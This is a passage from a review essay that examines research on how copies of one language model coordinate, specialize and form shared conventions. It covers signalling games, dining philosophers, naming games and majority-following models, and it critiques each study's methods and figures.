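Copies might have an advantage in agreeing on a signal, because each could assume that the other thinks as it does. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed whether "on" means cat or dog. She can also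 give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5.

As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When Hayler and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player was an identical instance of the same model, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model seems to have treated "on" as the natural signal for whichever animal it saw. Knowing that its partner is a copy helps a model only if it settles on the same convention in every role and situation. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat without the added sentence, so it could play well with itself.

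Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 0% to 74% as Hayler and colleagues increased its reasoning.

In another of their games, which is closer to dividing up work, two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one, so one must let the other through. Hayler and colleagues compare it to a video of two Waymo robotaxis stuck at a narrow passage because each was trying to yield. The copies usually managed to swap. The swap can be done in five turns, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast took 5.6 on average, while copies of GPT-5.2 took 8.9. Because the agents could keep trying, chance eventually let one go ahead, and after that their positions were different.

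In a similar game, both agents must cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for too long. Hayler and colleagues tried a prompt that ruled out arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. This prompt had solved the cat-and-dog game, but on the bridge it raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. Copies that need different roles have to accept an arbitrary choice about who does what.

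Current models do much better when they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play cooperative games and spent up to two hours improving them. The study then paired programs from separate runs. In one layout of a cooking game, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with a partner from the same run and 196 with one from a different run. For a standard reinforcement-learning method, the score fell from 172 to 36. The programs took complementary roles and formed conventions during play. This is consistent with the limit on identical copies, because the players had different roles from the start and could respond to each other over many steps, and the newer models were good at using such differences.

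### Turns and talk

If one agent can see what another has chosen, as the Sid villagers could, and the model uses that information, the two agents no longer draw from the same distribution and the limit doesn't apply.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested copies of one model on the dining philosophers, a classic computer-science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork at once, each philosopher holds one fork and nobody can eat. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting at the same time got stuck in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. When the Gemini copies acted one after another, they never got stuck in 30 runs.

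Talking helped only if it went on long enough. With one round of messages before each move, the copies still got stuck in 86.7% of runs, but with three rounds they didn't get stuck in any of 20 runs. In a single round, all five write their messages before reading anyone else's, so the messages have the same symmetry problem as the moves. In later rounds, each copy can respond to the others' plans, as the four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft could in their chat. A rule based on numbering worked as well as talking. When even-numbered philosophers were told to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, they never got stuck.

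Taking turns removes the symmetry but doesn't guarantee that anything gets done. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when they moved one at a time, largely because they kept waiting until the run ended. Taking turns is also slower. Copies of GPT-5.2 ate 0.446 meals per time step when they acted at the same time and 0.115 when they took turns.

### Teams of copies at work

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) points out that in practice, several agents in a system often run on the same model with separate contexts and no shared memory. If three such agents start on a list of software bugs at the same time, they may well all pick the same bug first. In a simulated rescue mission in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), agents running on a Qwen model at temperature 0 crowded into the same room seven times, compared with once for a simple hand-written method.

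The easiest remedy is to have the harness hand out tasks one at a time and mark each as taken. If agents can't communicate, the developer can number them and give them all the same rule for dividing the work. A more capable model can't replace these remedies when the copies get identical inputs and must each choose once, at the same time, because the same limit applies to every model.

If agents can try again after a conflict, it may be better to let them resolve it themselves. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) recorded 8,511 conflicts among agents running on seven models, 98% of them over goals. Teams finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner, depending on the model, when the model decided how to resolve a conflict than when a fixed rule based on the agents' numbers did.

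Any of these methods can give two copies different tasks for the moment, but an agent that takes the third task on one list may take the first task on the next list. An agent becomes a specialist only if something, such as memory or competition, keeps it doing the same kind of work.

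## What makes differences between copies appear and last?

A copy that has fished once becomes a fisher only if something makes it more likely than its neighbours to fish again. In the experiments so far, the cause has been the copy's memory, its earlier wins, a skill level that grows with practice, or the way it takes the other copies into account. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and in several studies the experimenters supplied either the initial difference or the rule that preserved it.

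### Local history

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten ran on a small Llama 2 model from Meta. They started without personalities or memories and differed only in name and position. At each step, each agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, summarized its own situation, and chose a move. The harness put the summary into the agent's next prompt as its memory, so each agent kept reading its own account of what had happened to it.

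A loop like this preserves chance differences. Some agents began to mention landmarks and objects, although the grid was empty. Their neighbours read these messages and wrote about the same things, so one cluster of agents talked about a cave and a hill while another talked about treasure and trees. Hashtags spread the same way. One agent used three in the first step, its neighbour copied them, and an agent that joined the cluster later used them too.

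By the end, the messages had clustered around a few topics, while the agents' memories had become less alike. Some of that difference may be trivial, since every prompt included the agent's name and coordinates and a summary could repeat them.

Takata and colleagues also gave the agents a 93-question version of the Myers-Briggs personality test, which sorts people into 16 types. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth differed by one letter. After 100 steps there were five types, including four "inspectors" and three "commanders", which the researchers interpret as followers and leaders. This is weak evidence of roles, because on three of the test's four scales the agents started near the midpoint, where a few changed answers are enough to flip a letter. Conversation also may not have caused all of the change. Agents 3 and 7, which seem to have had little or no contact with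 any cluster, both changed to "commander". An agent walking alone still builds up a memory, and in the budget experiment by Zheng and colleagues, copies that only wrote to themselves also shifted their answers.

The same team later used a stronger model in a setting where agents had something to gain or lose. The El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, describes people who enjoy a bar only when it isn't crowded. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o around a bar on a grid and ran the simulation ten times for 1,000 steps. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside were told. The prompt described the place but set no task.

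In the run that Takata and colleagues describe in most detail, the agents soon split into a group that entered the bar and a group that gathered outside. Many of those outside went in later, but some stayed out until the end. Agent 18 repeatedly behaved differently from the rest, leaving the crowded bar and announcing that it was making space for others. Takata and colleagues call this an altruistic role that emerged without programming. But most of what the agents said depended on where they were. The same agent would invite others to join it on the way to the bar, write about waiting when it stood outside with a group, and praise the atmosphere once inside.

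The ten runs give better evidence that an agent's past affects what it does next. When the bar first became crowded, the agents that stayed had been inside longer, on average, than those that left within the next 50 steps. An agent that has been inside a long time has also read many of its own notes about being there, which may be why it stays. But a newcomer is probably still near the edge, where a single step takes it out, so position could explain part of the result.

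The agents' history may also explain a pattern that the study attributes to strategy. Agents outside the bar stayed where they were 39.0% of the time when it was comfortable and 81.2% of the time when it was crowded, even though they received no information about crowding and could not exchange messages with agents inside. Agents that had left the bar could have carried that information out. But it seems at least as likely that crowding came late in a run, when the agents still outside had already settled into groups and kept reading their own notes about waiting.

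### Early luck and competition

Competition can turn a lucky start into a speciality. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, shows this with eight learners that are simple statistical programs, not language models. In the example of cryptocurrency prices, the market in each round is rising, falling, moving sideways or volatile. Every learner picks one of five forecasting rules, and only the learner with the best result learns from that round.

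Li's worked example follows Agent 1, which starts with an affinity of 0.25 for each of four market conditions. In the first round the market is rising, and Agents 1 and 6 both pick a rule that follows long-term momentum and scores 0.90 on average in a rising market. Random noise adds 0.07 to Agent 1's score and takes 0.02 from Agent 6's, so Agent 1 wins by 0.97 to 0.88. Agent 1 then raises its estimate of the rule from 0.50 to 0.67. Its affinity for rising markets increases to 0.25 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.325, or 0.333 once the four affinities are rescaled to add up to 1. Agent 6 learns nothing, although it picked the same rule. Agent 1's better estimate helps it win more rounds in rising markets, and its affinity for them climbs to 0.42 after 50 rounds, 0.65 after 200 and 0.82 after 500, when its affinity for each of the other conditions has fallen to 0.06.

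Li measures specialization with the index 1 − H/log R, where H is the entropy of a learner's affinities and R is the number of conditions. The index is 0 when a learner's affinities are all equal and 1 when it has an affinity for only one condition. Agent 1's final affinities give an index of 0.52, but the value in the table of its history is 0.71, so the example is more reliable as an illustration of the mechanism than as a record of a run.

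In the experiments on six sets of real data, the index averaged 0.747, but those learners received a bonus for working in their favourite condition, which directly rewards specializing. Without the bonus the average was 0.329, compared with 0.127 for learners that picked rules at random. Competition therefore accounts for about a third of the rise above the random level, and the rest appeared only when Li added the bonus. Li calls competition the cause and the bonus an accelerant. The results support the claim that competition is enough for some specialization, but strong specialization required the bonus.

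Whether copies of a language model would separate in this way depends on what the losers learn. In Li's setup, losers learn nothing from the round, so they can't copy the winner. In a village like the ones in *Project Sid*, an agent that does well at fishing may tell everyone, and its neighbours can take up fishing too. Luck would be more likely to produce specialists if only the winner benefited from its success, for example if the first good baker kept all the customers and the other bakers had to find other work. Li also expects specialization to weaken if several learners can win each round.

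### Accumulated skill

Practice can have a similar effect without competition. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues simulated a farming society of 18 agents for 30 rounds, mainly with DeepSeek-V3. They were testing the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's account of rural China, in which obligations weaken with social distance. The agents formed communities, discussed who should do what, and divided their labour among three goods. The simulation then pooled each community's output and shared it out according to preferences fixed at the start.

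An agent's output of a good was the share of its labour spent on that good times log(1 + skill), and its skill in the good grew each round by that same share. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in every good and spends ten full rounds on good A. Its skill in A rises to 12, so a full round on A now yields log 13 instead of log 3, or 2.3 times as much as before. A round on good B still yields log 3, so the agent would produce less than half as much if it switched to B, even if it had never interacted with another agent.

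Ji and colleagues report a "division lock-in" of 0.972 when all agents began with equal skills and 0.985 when each group began with a different strength, and they take this as evidence of a stable division of labour. Lock-in is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. For lists a and b, it is the sum of the products a_i b_i divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no entry is negative, the result ranges from 0, when no position is nonzero in both lists, to 1, when the proportions are identical.

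The study defines lock-in first as the similarity between an agent's preferences and its skills, and then as the similarity between its labour and its skills. Both definitions compare an agent only with itself, so an agent with equal skills that always splits its time equally among the three goods scores exactly 1 on the second measure, although it hasn't specialized. An agent that spends all 30 rounds on good A ends with skills of 32, 2 and 2, and scores 0.996 on the same measure. A village of complete generalists could therefore score higher than a village of complete specialists. Ji and colleagues also measure how concentrated each agent's labour is in the last fifth of the rounds, which would distinguish these villages, but they base their claim about specialization on lock-in.

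The researchers also set much of the society's structure in advance, including family ties, preferences and initial skills. In the 0.985 condition, these skills already divided the agents into three specialized groups. When the researchers removed the parts of the agents that handled emotion, moral judgment and social identity, lock-in stayed just as high, at 0.979 compared with 0.971. They conclude that stable specialization comes largely from the language model itself. But the simpler agents still had skill levels, and if these grew with practice as before, the skill rule alone could have produced the high score. The comparison also gives figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini that are identical to three decimal places on several measures, so it is hard to count the two models as separate confirmations.

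### Attention to others

In *Project Sid*, agents that could not form profiles of each other took on similar roles and did not keep them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examined a more limited kind of attention to other agents, in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that never saw what the others did. Each agent named a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

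Suppose ten agents must choose numbers that add up to 200. If they all say 25, the total is 250, and if they all then drop to 15, it is 150. Copies that react the same way can keep overcorrecting for a long time. The group has a better chance if some agents keep their numbers while others adjust, and human groups reliably solve this game by developing complementary roles. In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%, presumably because more random choices made the copies less alike.

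Riedl then ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. When agents had only the rules of the game, the differences between them were noise and temporary drift from random sampling. When each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality traits and values, the differences were steadier, and some agents consistently guessed lower than others. One agent cited its experience with cattle as a reason for starting near the middle. Adding an instruction to think about what other agents might do produced lasting differences in even more groups. Riedl suggests that the agents' predictions about each other, based on the shared record of results, turned small differences between personas into self-reinforcing roles.

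The experiment shows that attention to others can strengthen differences that a prompt has already supplied. It can't show that attention creates differences among identical copies, because no group had the instruction without the personas. The result fits the ball-clearing games of Yuan and colleagues, where identical copies that tried to predict each other often made the same wrong guess.

Riedl also tested whether the groups were more than the sum of their members. The test uses mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess, the score is

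I(V now; V next round) − the sum over all agents of I(X_k now; V next round).

A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. After a correction for chance, the typical score was positive under all three prompts, including the one where agents differed only by noise. So a group can pass a test of emergence without stable roles. On a different measure, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than chance with the plain prompt or with personas alone, but clearly better with the added instruction.

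The steadier roles did not make the groups reliably more successful, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Across all the groups, success was more likely when agents supplied different information and were also aligned with each other, but neither predicted success alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that the parts of any system must become different, through their design or through what happens to them, before they can complement each other. Parts that are clones or move in lockstep all provide the same information.

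The game gave similar results with three other models, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting. Copies of the reasoning model Qwen3 had the opposite problem and sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might be thinking.

### How large are the differences?

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) compared copies of one model directly with a mixed group. The study covers 208 runs and 13,786 messages in 12 sets of conditions. In most of them, agents discussed how to develop a food-delivery app with €50,000 and three months. Their prompts contained only a name and a list of the other agents. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, including small talk, taking the lead, agreeing and giving technical detail, and a label counted only if both models assigned it.

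The labels give each agent a behaviour profile, and cosine similarity measures how alike two profiles are. Using just two behaviours, suppose one agent leads in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another leads in 10% and agrees in 40%. Their similarity is (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.47. A third agent that leads in 20% and agrees in 5% does both half as often as the first, but their similarity is 1 because the measure depends only on the balance between behaviours.

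The profiles of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.89). In groups of seven different models, the average was 0.56 (0.48 to 0.65). Each average comes from 21 runs.

Even the small difference among the copies may be mostly chance. An agent normally wrote 11 messages in a run, too few to measure its habits reliably. If every copy had a 40% chance of giving technical detail in a message, a 20% chance of taking the lead, and a 10% chance of each of the other three behaviours, two copies would still have an average similarity of only about 0.8 after 11 messages. The same noise lowers the similarity in the mixed groups, so it does not explain the gap between 0.85 and 0.56.

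The comparison between mixed groups and groups of copies has two other limits. El Kandoussi tested copies of only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and copies of another model might vary more or less. The mixed groups also contained an eighth agent whose model the host had withdrawn, so it sent the group an error notice on each of its turns. The groups of copies had no such agent to react to.

El Kandoussi argues that the differences came from interaction, because agents working alone showed any of the five behaviours in only 4.2% of messages, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. But an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with, so most of these behaviours could not occur. The test with an empty prompt is more informative. Without their names and the list of members, the seven different models had a similarity of 0.89, about the same as the eight copies, so different weights were not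 enough to produce different behaviour in the conversation. When the prompt used the models' real names instead of neutral labels such as "Agent-A", similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77, as all the agents became more technical.

A short group chat may also fail to reveal differences between copies. In both of Takata's studies, messages became alike while memories stayed distinct. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) found a similar split over about twelve weeks. They gave six agents persistent memories, internet access and limited budgets, and let them choose their own activities. Each agent could edit files describing its identity and how it should act, and the harness added these files to its context each time it became active. An interest recorded in the files would shape what the agent did next.

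Masumori and colleagues scored how much the agents' writings differed in meaning. The score is near 0 when the agents' texts overlap and approaches 1 when each agent's texts form a tight, separate cluster. For work the agents did without being prompted by a message, the score rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. For their conversations on Discord, it stayed near 0 throughout. The researchers caution that the score reflects the agents' concerns and behaviour, "not a stable personality".

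The agents also ran on different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drove sami and uro, Gemini 3.1 Pro drove liv and ne, GPT-5.4 drove an agent called me, and Gemma 4 drove nyx. Different models alone don't easily explain a score that started near zero. But in late April, while the score was rising, the researchers removed an instruction against having independent goals and told the agents that they were artificial life. These changes probably gave the agents more freedom to follow separate interests. The researchers say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the changes from emergence.

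The six agents include two pairs of copies. In one pair, sami collected its essays in a book and sold one copy of the book to a stranger for $5, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The published score combines all six agents, so it doesn't show how far sami and uro diverged, or whether they differed more than two agents on different models did.

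## How does a population of one model settle on a shared convention?

So far the difficulty has been getting copies to differ, but a convention requires them to make the same choice. Even copies of one model start out scattered across the available options when the model doesn't favour any of them. In several experiments they still came to agree, either because each copy tried to match one partner at a time or because it could see what the majority had chosen.

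### Lewis and the telephone

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in his book *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, from Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes. Either person could ring back as long as the other waited. If both rang, both found the line busy, and if neither did, the call did not resume. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back.

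Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of behaving that nearly everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided that the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked as well, such as having the other person ring back when a call is cut off. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A convention can form without anyone proposing it or voting on it, because once a solution has worked a few times, people expect others to remember it and so have a reason to repeat it.

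### The naming game

Lewis's account leaves open how a large group gets from many options to one when its members only ever deal with each other in pairs. The naming game is a simple model of this process. The AI researcher Luc Steels introduced it in 1995 to study how a shared vocabulary could arise, and the physicist Andrea Baronchelli and others published a minimal version in 2006. The agents, which are a few lines of code with no language model, need a name for one object and start without any words. The program repeats four steps:

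1. Pick two agents at random, one as the speaker and one as the hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its vocabulary, or invents a word if it has none.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its vocabulary.
4. If the hearer does know the word, both agents delete all their other words.

A run with four agents might go like this:

| Game | What happens | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
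|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada invents "mip" and says it to Ben | mip | mip | – | – |
| 2 | Cleo invents "tof" and says it to Dan | mip | mip | tof | tof |
| 3 | Ben says "mip" to Cleo | mip | mip | tof, mip | tof |
| 4 | Cleo says "mip" to Ada, who knows it | mip | mip | mip | tof |
| 5 | Ada says "mip" to Dan | mip | mip | mip | tof, mip |
| 6 | Dan says "mip" to Ben, who knows it | mip | mip | mip | mip |

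After game 3, almost as many agents knew one word as the other, and Cleo could just as easily have said "tof" in game 4. Ada would then have learned "tof", and three agents would have known each word. Instead, Cleo happened to say "mip", and from then on a hearer was more likely to know "mip" than "tof". This is called symmetry breaking, in which options that start out equal come to differ.

### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

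In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a language model play repeated games in pairs. For each game, the harness picked two copies at random, and both chose a letter at the same time from the same list of ten. Each copy gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt showed its own letter, its partner's letter and the points from its last five games. This history was empty at the start. The harness shuffled the list for every copy in every game so that copies could not match simply by choosing the first letter.

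The sample prompt in Ashery and colleagues' supplement describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the model had to say what Player 1 should pick. The prompt does not mention a population. But the partner kept changing, so the five moves listed for Player 2 could come from five different copies of the model. Each copy therefore saw a small sample of the population's choices, presented as the history of a single player.

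All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached a shared convention. Groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, while the older Llama 2 70B took longer. If each round, which covers the whole population, contains as many games as there are agents, as in a later study by the same group, each agent had played about 30 games by round 15. As in the naming game, several letters were about equally popular at first, then one pulled ahead and quickly displaced the rest. Once a group agreed on a letter, it kept it indefinitely.

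When the copies had ten letters to choose from, their agreement clearly depended on interaction, not only on their being the same model. Few games succeeded at the start, and different runs of the same model could end on different letters, although some letters won more often than chance would explain. Groups also converged when they had 200 members or a choice of 26 letters, but the run with 26 letters is weaker evidence that interaction produced the agreement, because copies overwhelmingly picked "A" before they had played a single game.

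### How private points produce a common letter

No copy gained anything from agreement across the group. But the way to score points with a random partner is to pick whatever letter most potential partners are using. If a share q of them use a letter, playing that letter earns on average

100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50 points.

Two copies each gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. When ten letters are equally popular, a copy loses an average of 35 points per game whichever letter it chooses. If 40% of the group uses F and 25% uses J, choosing F gains 10 points on average and choosing J loses 12.5. Each copy that switches to F raises the average score for everyone else who chooses F. Once the whole group uses F, a copy that chooses another letter loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so it has no reason to switch.

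The copies don't have access to these shares, so they choose based on their last five games. Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responded to its first games when it could choose only between the letters Q and M. It repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and changed letters 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

These two habits alone would not produce a convention. When a copy that plays Q meets one that plays M and both switch, the totals stay the same. For one letter to gain ground, some copies have to keep their letter after a failure while others switch. The measurements show an early sign of this. A copy whose first game failed with M switched 99.5% of the time, but one that had already succeeded with M before failing switched only 84% of the time. For Q the difference was much smaller, 95% against 94%. If further successes make copies even less likely to switch,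 those using the more common letter will switch less often because they succeed more often, and their letter will spread.

The points may have had to counteract the models' tendency to compete. Ashery and colleagues note that the models often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the other's score, even though the game rewarded both players equally.

By Lewis's standard, the result is only partly a convention. The letter was arbitrary, every copy used it, and the points gave each copy a reason to use it as long as the others did. But the copies had never been told about the population, so they could hardly have expectations about it or common knowledge of its habits, which only the experimenters could see. The result is still a convention in the simpler sense, which doesn't require such knowledge, because each copy chose its letter based on what its partners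 had played.

### Groups that never settle

Reward and memory usually lead to agreement, but not always. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the game in much larger groups, with pairs of words such as "short" and "tall" instead of letters. Calling a model for every move would have been too expensive, but with two words and up to five remembered games, a copy can have only 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose each word after each history, then ran the game from a table of these probabilities. In checks, the results closely matched those from groups that called the model directly.

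Groups of GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, some with around 10,000 members, always reached agreement. Over a middle range of sizes, the typical time to agreement grew with the logarithm of group size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of rounds.

Copies of Llama 3.1 settled on one word from most pairs, but large groups often failed to do so with "old" and "young" or with "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues calculated that agreement on either word is unstable. When a few copies use the other word, more copies switch to it, so the group stays mixed. In small groups of Qwen's QwQ-32B, a few runs with "husband" and "wife" also failed to reach agreement. All these games awarded points in the same way, so whether a convention forms also depends on how the model reacts to its history with particular words.

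### Agreement without points or memory

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), removed both the reward and the memory. Their agents chose between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z, and half of the group started with each. At every step the harness picked one agent at random and showed it every other agent's current option, listed under random names, but not its own. The prompt described the others as the agent's friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent's answer became its new option.

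Some models strongly prefer one option whatever the others choose, especially if the options are "yes" and "no". The researchers therefore used letters and kept swapping their meanings at random, so that a small preference for the letter k would favor each meaning equally often. The copies also could not have agreed only because they all preferred the same letter.

In groups of 50, where each agent had about ten turns, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. Copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Copies of Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach complete agreement in the time allowed.

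To describe the state of a group, De Marzo and colleagues define m as the number of agents holding one option minus the number holding the other, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and complete agreement gives 1 or −1. If 30 out of 50 agents hold k, m is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. The probability that an agent picks k then approximately follows the rule

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

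The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When β is 0, every agent is equally likely to pick either option. When m is 0.2, an agent picks k with a probability of 58% if β is 0.8, 65% if β is 1.5 and 83% if β is 4. Physicists use the same rule for an idealized magnet whose atoms each tend to line up with the average of all the others. The rule fitted nine of the ten models well. The tenth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went slightly against the majority when the two sides were close.

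### Why the majority force has to exceed 1

If all the agents updated at once, on average a share P(m) of them would then hold k and the rest would hold z. The new value of m would therefore be P(m) − (1 − P(m)), which equals tanh(βm). A majority grows when tanh(βm) is larger than the current m.

If a group starts with a slight majority of m = 0.2 and β is 1.5, the next values of m are about 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.68. The growth slows as the curve flattens, and m settles near 0.86, where tanh(1.5 × 0.86) is also 0.86. If β is 0.8, the next values are about 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08, and the majority shrinks toward zero. For small majorities tanh(βm) is almost the same as βm, so each update multiplies the majority by about β. The majority grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. In the experiment agents update one at a time, which makes the path smoother but doesn't change where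 m settles.

An evenly split group with β above 1 won't stay even for long, because a few random choices will give one side a small lead and the rule will enlarge it. Which side wins depends on chance, as with "mip" and "tof".

A β just above 1 still doesn't produce complete agreement. With m at 0.86, 93% of the agents hold the winning option, so in a group of 50, three or four disagree at any moment, though not always the same ones. Complete agreement in a group of N agents roughly requires β to be greater than half the natural logarithm of N. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about N × e^(−2β), which is below 1 only when β is above that threshold. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold more carefully. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group whose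 β lies between 1 and this threshold keeps a stable majority but will almost never become unanimous.

### How large can the group be?

Larger groups need a higher majority force (β) to reach complete agreement, but De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models β falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the point where β drops to the minimum needed for agreement. Smaller groups agree quickly, but in larger ones the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice they stay divided.

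The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its majority force was still well above the threshold in groups of 1,000, the largest they tried. Direct evidence for the largest groups is thin, since the agreement time for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo was measured in a single run.

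In another test, 150 copies of Llama 3 70B had about ten turns each and were then split into groups by the option they held. Each new group repeated the process, splitting again if its members disagreed, until the groups were small enough to be stable. A group of 25 copies quickly reached full agreement.

The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, overstates the result when it concludes that the best models outdo humans at reaching a shared solution. As Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions,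 while these agents only saw a list of choices. A crowd of 1,000 people looking at a running tally of two meaningless letters might also agree quickly, but the study did not test one. De Marzo himself rejects the broader reading, telling Dolan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination that "says nothing about division of labor".

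The naming game did not show the same limit. This may be because each copy reads five past games whether the group has 24 members or 10,000, while in De Marzo's experiment every additional agent adds a line to the list that the others have to read.

### Can the copies read the list?

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the limit comes from perception. If 55% of the agents hold k, the ratio of k to z is the same in a group of 100 as in a group of 1,000, so a model that read the list perfectly would respond the same way to both. A model that reads long lists less accurately may miss the slight majority in the larger group. Its measured β then falls, even though it is just as likely to follow a majority it notices.

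Itkin gave De Marzo's prompt to six models. The models whose majority force β fell as the group grew had difficulty only with close splits. When three quarters of the entries in the list were the same option, these models chose it every time, however long the list was. Itkin then added the exact counts to GPT-4o's prompt, and its β no longer fell as the group grew. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in counting the entries.

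But De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether the models could count, and accuracy fell only modestly as the lists grew. They gave the models a plain sequence of letters and asked which letter was more frequent. On sequences close to an even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time with 51 letters and 80% with 501, while GPT-4o scored 83% and 76%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority even in groups of 20. The researchers concluded that the social wording of the prompt mattered as well as the ability to count. Itkin similarly asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, and its measured sensitivity did not fall with length. Itkin takes this as support for the perception account, but it seems to conflict with a simple version of that account, because the model could evidently read the list when that was all it had to do.

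Both sets of results would make sense if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list but doesn't do so carefully when asked what it wants to support. Adding the counts would then give the model information it hadn't worked out for itself. Asking the model to count the list itself before choosing would test this explanation.

The two studies also define critical size differently. For Itkin, it is the group size at which β drops to 1 and a lasting majority becomes impossible, while for De Marzo and colleagues it is the size at which unanimity becomes impossible. Itkin measured a β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model at every size and reports an infinite critical size. By De Marzo's threshold, the same β supports unanimity only in groups of up to about 45. In a group of 1,000, it would produce a stable majority with roughly 27 dissenters.

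Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900, while De Marzo puts it at about 80. The studies use different thresholds, which explains part of the gap. Itkin also says that his method overestimates β in small groups. The two studies disagree more than Itkin's comparison table suggests. The table lists De Marzo's GPT-4o figure as unreported and the Llama 3 figure as about 50, but De Marzo's paper gives about 80 for GPT-4o and about 30 for Llama 3.

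### Newer models

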